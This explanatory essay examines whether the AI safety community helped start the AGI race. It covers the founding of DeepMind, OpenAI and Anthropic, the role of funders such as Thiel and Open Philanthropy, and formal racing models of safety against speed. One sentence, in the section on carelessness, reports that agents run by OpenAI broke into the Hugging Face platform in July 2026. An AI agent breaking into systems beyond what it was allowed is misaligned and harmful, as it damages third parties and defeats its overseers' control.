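# Did the AI safety community start the AI race or soften it?

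## What is the accusation, and whom does it concern?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. All three want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and all three drew some of their founders, money or early staff from a loose network of people who thought AGI might end in catastrophe. Members of this network, the AI safety community, have argued for years over whether they helped start the race they wanted to prevent. A race means a contest in which developers give up caution, or move faster, because they fear a rival will build AGI first.

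The sharpest recent accusations that the AI safety community started the AI race come from inside that community. In April 2026 the writer Scott Alexander said on X that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the community's oldest organisation, had introduced DeepMind to its funders and got Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI before they became the first co-chairs of OpenAI. He was answering Rob Bensinger, a writer long associated with MIRI. Bensinger had blamed effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, for being a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading labs.

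### The safety community

The AI safety community has no membership list, so it is easiest to identify through its organisations. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, begins its institutional history in July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took the name MIRI in 2013. Until 2006 the institute stated its purpose as “Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence”. The safety community's first organisation therefore set out to build such an AI, and only later turned to warning about it.

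An academic branch followed in 2005 with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. The web forum LessWrong grew out of essays Yudkowsky wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. LessWrong became the place where people who worried about AI read one another's work, and where newcomers could learn the whole set of ideas without meeting anybody.

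Around 2013, people worried about AI grew closer to the effective altruism movement, which brought larger sums of money. The movement's most important funder for this story is Open Philanthropy, which began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In announcing the new name, it took credit for having “jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security” from 2015 on (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its funding for safety could come close to funding for a lab. In 2017, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, it gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI.

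The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, worked more in public. It is best known for open letters, including a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Its early relations with the labs were friendly. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced itself, the institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015) reprinted the launch statement in full.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study, argues that these bodies belong to one community. It describes several overlapping groups that have merged into a single “epistemic community”, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The study identifies four practices that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations, where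 they keep drawing on the same ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly describes researchers who built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities.

The accusation depends on this dispersal, which lets a critic treat what one person does at a company as something the community did. This is also the accusation's weakest point, because people who share forums and funders can disagree about nearly everything that matters to it. In 2026 they disagreed about how likely an AI takeover was, whether to campaign for a pause, and whether their colleagues had spoken honestly.

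### Core and edge

The core of the AI safety community consists mainly of Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the staffs of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the regulars of LessWrong, and the people at Open Philanthropy who made its AI grants. They focused on the risk of catastrophe from AI, and most of them did so for a living.

Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are at the edge of the AI safety community. Thiel was a key funder of the early field, and a summary of a WIRED article, *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also lists him among the first large investors in DeepMind. He seems to have stopped giving to AI safety in 2015. Musk gave money and, from about 2014, a great deal of publicity. Altman spoke publicly about the danger before he helped start OpenAI, but he came from start-up investing. Hassabis ran DeepMind and knew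 the arguments well, but he had wanted to build AI for its own sake.

Some people are hard to classify wherever the line is drawn. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind with Hassabis, read and commented on LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another key funder of the early field and later led the first investment round in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders.

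Whom the accusation concerns depends on how membership in the community is defined. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recalls that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. If sharing that belief is enough for membership, the heads of all three labs belong, and the community founded the whole frontier of the industry. But hundreds of other researchers and executives signed too, and many of them had nothing to do with MIRI or effective altruism. If members must have worked in or funded the community's organisations, the list is much shorter, and the community's contribution is limited to introductions, arguments, grants and hires.

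The verdict depends partly on what we call the accused group. A charge against readers of Yudkowsky can include the founding of DeepMind, but a charge against effective altruists as such hardly can, because DeepMind dates from 2010, before effective altruism was an organised movement.

The most useful definition of the safety community allows a broad range of beliefs but requires some involvement. It covers the loose network of researchers, writers, funders and forum users who have treated advanced AI as a possible catastrophe since the 2000s. Thiel and Musk belong to it for the years they funded it, while Altman and Hassabis are outsiders whom its ideas reached. Whatever definition is used, the same one has to apply to both blame and credit. Someone who disowns Altman when OpenAI speeds up cannot then claim OpenAI's safety rules as the community's achievement. Likewise, a critic who counts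 Musk as an insider in order to blame the community for OpenAI must also credit it with whatever caution the founders brought with them.

### The three labs

The dates, names and purposes below come mostly from OpenAI's launch announcement (2015) and Anthropic's first funding announcement (2021).

| Lab | Founded | Founders | First backers | Stated reason for existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Peter Thiel and others | To “solve intelligence” and use the result on other problems |
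| OpenAI | December 2015, as a non-profit | Sam Altman and Elon Musk (co-chairs), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven other researchers and engineers | Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys, YC Research; $1 billion pledged | To advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a return |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI | Jaan Tallinn (lead investor), James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and others; $124 million | To make AI more capable, general and reliable, and deploy it to people's benefit |

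The backers do overlap. Thiel appears twice, and Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic's first round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to effective altruist causes, led the second round of $580 million, which Anthropic announced when it had around 40 staff. But the table also includes Amazon, Infosys and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who are not regarded as members of the safety community.

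Anthropic's first announcement promised both safety research and “more capable” systems. Safety work makes AI systems less dangerous, while capabilities work makes them more able. The company listed GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020, alongside *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a founding paper of the safety field, as the team's earlier work. The same people had done both kinds of work and presented it to investors as one record.

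### Four claims in one accusation

People who say that the community “started the race” may mean any of these:

1. The community spread the belief that AGI was possible and would matter enormously.
2. It helped to found particular labs, through introductions, money and staff.
3. Those labs made AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been.
4. Those labs made the competition less careful than it would otherwise have been.

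Letters, investment records and the memories of those present can do much to settle whether the community spread the belief and helped to found the labs. It is harder to establish whether the community made AI development faster or more careful, because that means comparing what happened with what would have happened without its actions, and there is no record of the latter.

DeepMind shows that someone can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. They may grant that Legg had absorbed Yudkowsky's arguments before he helped start the company, and that it found investors through the same circle, yet think that AI would have advanced about as fast without it. OpenAI's own launch statement attributed the surprises of the preceding years to deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades and which had begun to give the best results in recognising images, translating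 text and transcribing speech. Google and Facebook could see those results as well as anyone. Without DeepMind, the leader might have been a firm whose founders had never thought about the danger, in which case DeepMind made the competition more careful. Some people in the community hold this position.

The safety community could also have made AI development both faster and more careful. Alexander concedes that the world might have gained a couple of years if safety-minded people had stayed out of the labs, but he thinks less careful companies would have led during that time.

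Accusers tend to move from the founding of labs to the labs' effects without acknowledging the step. The effective altruist blogger henryaj is more open about it than most in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. He points to two advances in which effective altruists had a large part. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers and turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. The second is the discovery of scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve as they make it bigger, and so made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. He then admits that all this might have happened anyway. His examples are good evidence of who did the work, but they don't show how long the rest of the field would have taken to do it.

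Another version of the carelessness charge doesn't depend on any view about speed. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The computer scientist Cal Newport then called the company's behaviour negligent in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He accepted that OpenAI's interest in a stock-market listing may have added pressure, but thought that much of the labs' irresponsible conduct came from a commitment to futurist ideas. If he is right, the belief in AGI does damage whether or not AGI ever comes. His evidence is conversations with unnamed people connected to the companies, which is weak support for a claim about motives.

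### Did company heads invent the danger?

People often confuse these accusations with a separate charge that the heads of AI companies invented the risk of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, answered that charge in 2026 on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, with a year-by-year account of her own life. In 2008 she wrote to Yudkowsky to ask why he thought AI risk deserved his time. In 2009 she went to stay with people who worried about it, and found about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco, and many more commenting on the blogs. DeepMind appears in her account in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old, she led a survey of AI experts in which the median answer was a 5% chance of an "extremely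 bad" outcome such as human extinction.

This is one participant's memoir, but the dates are easy to check, and they settle the question of invention. The idea is older than anything in her list. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Whether company heads *use* the idea as publicity is a separate question, as one of Grace's readers replied. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that they do. It observes that American and European policy papers of 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. It adds that the president of the European Commission took up the language of extinction in September 2023, months after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had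 signed the extinction statement, and praised the industry's voluntary rules at almost the same time. By contrast, *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy* finds that the chiefs of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly play the danger down. If talk of extinction simply helped sell AI, they would presumably do more of it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, but he allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate them, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

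Grace's defence has an awkward implication for the AI safety community. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not invent the idea that AGI was coming and might be terrible, they learned it from somebody. They may have learned it from science fiction or I. J. Good, but the people in her chronology were holding summits on the subject and looking for donors in Silicon Valley before any of the three men's companies existed.

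## How could a shared community start a race, or soften one?

The AI safety community could make a race worse by adding competitors, or milder by making those competitors mind losing to one another less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both effects in a small mathematical model. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a technical report in October 2013, two years before OpenAI began. People at the core of the community had therefore worked out why another lab might be dangerous before anyone in their circle helped start OpenAI or Anthropic.

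### The racing model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one counts. The model needs five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, meaning its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the highest possible capability. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. When μ is small, cutting corners can win it.
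- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1: how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win safely than to win itself.

Each team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins, so any safety a team adds lowers its score by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0 whoever causes it. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

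Enmity in this sense is narrower than dislike, because it covers only how someone would feel about a rival building safe AI. Someone who would be delighted by that, but expects the rival to be reckless, has an enmity of zero.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We want to find the Nash equilibrium, the value of s at which no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

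Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The shortcut works like ε of extra skill, and skill is spread over a range of width μ.
2. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e), which is s·e. The expected gain is therefore ε·s·e/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

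At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s·e/μ = 1/n. Since safety can't exceed 1, this gives

s = min(1, μ/(n·e)),

which is the solution Armstrong and colleagues reach. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The derivation also shows why extra teams are dangerous. The number of teams, n, appears only in the loss from taking a shortcut. A shortcut raises a team's chance of winning by as much against many rivals as against one, but with more rivals the team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcut causes the disaster. The gain shrinks along with s, because winning with an AI that will probably fail is not worth much, and this limits how far teams will cut safety.

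### Adding a third lab

With μ at 1, two teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Adding a third team with the same enmity lowers safety to 0.33 and raises the risk to 67%. But if the three teams' enmity is only 0.5, safety is 0.67 and the risk is 33%, which is lower than the risk with two teams at the greatest enmity.

Safety depends only on the product n·e, the number of labs times the enmity between them. Going from two labs to three multiplies n by one and a half, so enmity has to fall by a third to keep safety where it was. With a fourth lab, it has to fall by a quarter of what remains. The accusation that the community started the race is about raising n, and the defence that it softened the race is about lowering e. Both can be true, in which case the net effect on safety depends on how much each one changed.

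Every team takes full precautions when the number of teams (n) multiplied by the enmity between them (e) is no greater than μ. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.25, four labs could compete without any loss of safety. The defence is therefore strongest if the founders really were nearly indifferent to which of them succeeded.

Enmity also lowers the racers' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff as safety/n + (1 − e)·safety·(n − 1)/n. For three teams with full enmity (e = 1), this is 0.11 each, but it would be 0.33 each if they could bind themselves to complete safety. All three would sign an agreement to do so, but each would then be tempted to break it.

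A team can have a motive to race even without enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity and, when nobody knows anybody's capability, choose the same level of safety. Suppose instead that one of two teams has zero enmity but expects its rival to choose a safety level of 0.2 regardless of what the first team does. At full safety, the first team would win only one race in fifty. With μ at 1, the model's payoffs make a safety level of 0.53 its best choice. If it is right about the rival, lowering its safety to that level raises the chance of a safe outcome from 22% to 27%. But if the rival would in fact have chosen full safety, the same decision raises the chance of disaster from zero to 40%.

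Anyone who founds a lab because the other labs seem careless is in roughly this position. A belief that AI could kill everyone may well reduce enmity, since survival then matters more than who wins. But it also encourages each founder to look for recklessness in everyone else.

### Knowing how far a rival has got

A close network spreads news about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for two further cases that differ in what teams know about each other. In one, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then take precautions, while weak teams cut corners to have any chance of winning. In the other, every team knows every capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. That level is just low enough that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to undercut, so a leader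 with a close rival takes few precautions.

With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Among the three friendlier teams, though, once each team knows its own capability, learning the others' makes them safer. The defence still holds when teams have this information, but the break-even points differ. Enmity has to fall by three eighths for a third lab to do no harm alongside two bitter rivals if teams know only their own capability, and by about a quarter if they know everyone's.

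*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for the idea that teams take risks when they are losing. But this evidence came from exploratory analysis, not from a prediction registered in advance. The risks in the experiment also fell only on whoever took them, whereas in the racing model one team's disaster ruins everyone.

### Rivals who can react

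In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. Newer models let teams do this, and in those models knowing about a rival can make the race safer.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each develop technology at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms can keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so a firm's best choice depends on what it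 expects the other to do.

In a worked example, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down, relative to its current profit. Slowing down would lose it only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing. If both firms started level and both slowed down, each would earn 0.40. A shared community could affect which outcome occurs by changing what its members expect of one another, without changing anyone's goals or profits. Restraint can become the sensible choice if they learn to expect it from each other, but the firms will race if they learn to expect betrayal.

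Information now has the opposite effect from the one in 2013. When a firm can see only the models its rival has released, the rival can build a secret lead before anyone responds, and a longer delay between building and release makes this more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Friends at different labs who know roughly what the other lab is building could in effect shorten it.

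Faster news about a rival can't be relied on to soften a race, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models firms that can stop for good but can't see at once whether a rival has stopped. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong, the firms race until disaster. If it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and somewhat faster news can make matters worse. It gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped, so a plan to stop together fails. Only much faster news makes it worthwhile to stop first and count on the rival to follow.

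*Racing to Ruin* also complicates the defence. In the version of its model with delayed news, firms cooperate more easily when a rival's progress does more damage to their profits, because they then gain more from a mutual stop. This doesn't refute the 2013 model, in which less enmity is always safer, because lost profit and enmity are different things. It does mean that making AI companies less commercially threatening to one another wouldn't necessarily slow them down.

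It also matters whether labs learn only how far a rival has got or also what methods it used. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In the paper's illustrative calculation, this lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. An effect of that size is unlikely in practice, because real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign competitors. A network that spreads rumours about who is ahead while the methods stay secret gets none of this benefit and may still make rivals nervous.

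### Ten people who might found a lab

All these models begin with labs that already exist. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) offers a reason why there might be too many labs even if everyone means well. When several people can each take a step that affects all the others, and each acts on their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best for the group. This is because the step needs only one person optimistic enough to take it, however many others think it a bad idea.

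Suppose that founding a lab would do more harm than good, and that ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that they should found one. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. With thirty people, it is about 96%. A community that gets more people to take AGI seriously increases the number who might make this mistake, even if each of them is careful.

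Discussion lowers the 65% when it turns ten separate decisions into fewer. If the ten pool what they know and follow one joint judgement, the figure falls to 10%, even if that judgement is no better than one person's. If they keep their separate views but nobody may go ahead without six votes out of ten, it falls to about one in 7,000. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists remedies of this sort: a group procedure for deciding, deliberation before acting, or a norm of deferring to the others. Deliberation is the weakest of these because it works only if it changes the optimist's mind.

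If the discussion changes nobody's mind and each person remains free to act, the chance that at least one of them founds a lab is still 65%. If it instead convinces them that AGI is near and that whoever builds it will shape the future, and this raises each person's chance of founding a lab from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one lab rises to 89%. Agreement doesn't reduce the risk if everyone has accepted the same bad argument. Once one person has founded a lab, the question for the others becomes whether they want it to be alone in the field, rather than whether such a lab should exist.

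The safety community had plenty of discussion but no way to make anyone follow a decision. It had no membership list and held no votes, and a person who wanted to start a company needed only some colleagues and an investor. Funders in the community could have made it harder to start a company by jointly refusing to invest, but they would have had to agree to do so, and a founder could still have gone to investors outside the community.

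The curse explains how a group could produce a harmful lab that most of its members opposed, but it cannot show that any particular lab was harmful. If the world needed a careful lab, a 65% chance of getting one is much better than 10%, and leaving the decision to the six-vote committee would have been a mistake. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes a similar objection to the original paper's remedy, a “principle of conformity” that would discourage people from acting alone. The essay points out that the paper itself concedes that the historical record does not support the principle.

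### What decides the number of labs, and how hostile they are?

The racing model takes the number of labs, n, as given, so it doesn't show whether a new lab adds to that number or replaces one that somebody else would have founded. It also leaves out time, which much of the accusation is about. It treats a race that ends in 2030 the same as one that ends in 2060, although the slower one gives safety researchers thirty more years.

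Gan's model takes speed into account. Each lab divides its computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and paying customers. In the main calculation, two labs get through the takeoff period in about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages themselves mean little. The rise in risk as labs are added is more informative, though it depends on how the danger is counted. These figures keep the industry's total danger at a given pace fixed as labs are added. If each new lab brings its own danger instead, labs may do less capability research as the field grows more crowded, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

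Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Safety-minded founders have defended themselves with a similar argument. In this model, their reasoning can be sincere, and correct for each of them, while the result is bad for all.

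Two independent models from 2026 support the part of the accusation that concerns n. They disagree more about whether one careful lab can slow the others. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down, and a government project that put safety first could have the same effect. This is the best formal support for founding a lab to make the industry safer, provided the commitment is credible.

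In Gan's model, each lab keeps some value if no catastrophe happens, whoever wins, and the commercial winner gets an extra prize. When one of N evenly matched labs slows down a little, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is larger than N(N − 2) times that value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs the prize is always large enough, but with three it has to be more than three times the value, and with four more than eight times. Each new lab therefore makes it harder for any lab, including the new one, to get its rivals to slow down by doing so itself.

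Shared safety research can also lead labs to speed up, which cancels part of its benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed. But safer AI makes speed less risky, so the labs put more of their computing power into capability research, and the chance falls only to 66%.

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a fixed number, the same for every pair of teams, and don't explain where it comes from. They suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A common background might also reduce it. But people who share a background can also fall out, and a lab founded after a quarrel raises both the number of teams and the enmity between them. OpenAI was founded out of distrust of Google, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI's leaders. In the racing model,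 two labs with μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.5 are completely safe. If a third lab splits off and the bad feeling raises enmity to 0.7, safety falls from 1 to 0.48.

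## What part did the safety community play in founding DeepMind?

When DeepMind's founders went looking for money in 2010, hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI, so there was no race to join. The safety community introduced them to their first large investor, who invested within months. Some of its members also shared the founders' hope that one careful lab could get so far ahead that nobody would try to catch it, but that hope had failed by the end of 2015.

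The main account of these years is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so a good deal of the story is probably Hassabis's own version.

### Shane Legg's thesis and prize

Shane Legg was the closest of the three founders to the safety community. He had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before he began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. TIME reports that he did so because he took his own forecast of human-level AI seriously. His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), examines how an ideal agent would behave in an environment it knows nothing about, and ends by discussing the wider implications of superintelligence.

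Legg's supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised the ideal agent, called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and uses the weighted mixture to predict where each possible action would lead. Then it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to check. But it gave Legg an exact standard for measuring real machines, and it made intelligence look like something an engineer could work towards.

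The thesis won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence* mentions the prize in announcing a talk by Legg at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009. The UK Transhumanist Association organised the talk, and the last topic listed was whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea.

Legg met Hassabis that year at University College London, where both were researchers. According to Mallaby, the two bonded over a lecture Legg gave on the dangers of AI, which may have been the one at Birkbeck.

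The prize rewarded a conviction that Legg already held. Hassabis didn't get his ambition from the safety community either. He had been set on AGI since he was 17, according to Shortform's *#870* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". So in DeepMind's case, the claim that the community spread the belief in AGI is weak, though the claim that it helped to found the company is much stronger.

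### The introduction to Peter Thiel

In August 2010 Legg took Hassabis to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, where Hassabis gave a talk. According to a profile on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, he began to say what he wanted to build, hesitated, and then said "AGI".

Peter Thiel, who was then paying for much of the Singularity Institute's work, held a cocktail party at his San Francisco town house. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player among under-14s, noticed a chessboard in the living room. He told the New York Times that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year and had expected to talk to Thiel about chess (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*). Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) in DeepMind,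 which made Thiel its first major investor.

Accounts agree that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, but they differ on how Hassabis came to know Yudkowsky. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders had a connection to him. Another review of Mallaby's book, *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit and Yudkowsky then introduced the pair to Thiel. In that account, Legg brought the company into Yudkowsky's circle, which was new to Hassabis. Either way, if Hassabis really did prepare for a year, he had picked out Thiel long before Yudkowsky introduced them.

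Securing the investment also took more than an introduction. In Mallaby's interview, Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, was the one who pushed for the deal. Thiel let his partners follow their own convictions, and Nosek backed DeepMind when most investors thought AI was a dead end. He flew to London for its board meetings.

Jaan Tallinn has said that he was not one of DeepMind's original funders, though people often name him as one alongside Thiel. His fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake was too small to give him much control, and his investment came too late to explain why DeepMind exists.

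Scott Alexander's claim that MIRI introduced DeepMind to "its funders" is therefore true of Thiel. It is also true, less directly, of Elon Musk. About two years after the party, Hassabis met Musk at a Founders Fund conference and went to lunch with him at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to settle Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. In this account Hassabis, rather than anyone at MIRI, alarmed Musk about AI, but Hassabis would probably not have been at the conference without Yudkowsky's introduction.

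### The hope that one lab would be enough

Hassabis did share one idea with the people at the Summit. He thought AI was most likely to be safe in a "singleton" scenario, where a single project builds superintelligence without competition. Passages quoted in the LessWrong *Book review* describe him imagining elite scientists at a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. The founders also believed that their understanding of the risks made them unusually fit to run such a project. Mustafa Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology you fear: "The goal is to mitigate the downsides."

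The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows why the idea appealed. A team with no rivals has no reason to neglect safety for speed. Even a team with a rival can be careful and still win if its lead is large enough. Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is 0.5 ahead on a scale with a maximum of 1. If enmity, meaning how much teams dislike losing to one another, is 0.5, the leader takes full precautions. If enmity is 1, it takes only half, because the second team would take great risks to overtake a more careful leader.

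So a leading lab needs both a lead and rivals who are fairly content to see it win. DeepMind's founders thought a lot about being careful, but they had much less control over whether other people would trust whoever owned the company.

The plan also required DeepMind to hire the best researchers, and by the end of 2012 it could no longer afford them. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a neural network that recognised common objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton instead held an auction among Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, almost twenty times what Thiel's side had first invested in DeepMind, and chose Google.

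At the auction in 2012, three of the world's richest technology companies were already bidding against one another for AI researchers, and none of them was going to send its people to a secluded centre under Hassabis. DeepMind had therefore lost any realistic chance of gathering all the talent in one place before OpenAI was founded in 2015. This makes it hard to accept the view, which Mallaby attributes to believers in the singleton, that OpenAI's founding was the Fall, though OpenAI may have made the competition more hostile.

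### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up that independence because he needed money. By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. London's venture capitalists were little help, and Hassabis was spending half his time raising funds in California, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*.

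Both reviews of Mallaby's book report that Musk drew Google's attention to DeepMind by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Metz and colleagues say only that Page saw DeepMind's system playing Atari games and wanted to get involved. If the boast mattered, Yudkowsky's introduction led, through Thiel and Musk, to Google, the buyer Musk would soon fear most.

DeepMind's founders asked any buyer to accept two conditions:

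1. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.
2. An independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology.

Google accepted the conditions and offered $650 million. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused them, according to Metz and colleagues. Musk also tried and failed to buy DeepMind in early 2014. Google bought the company that year.

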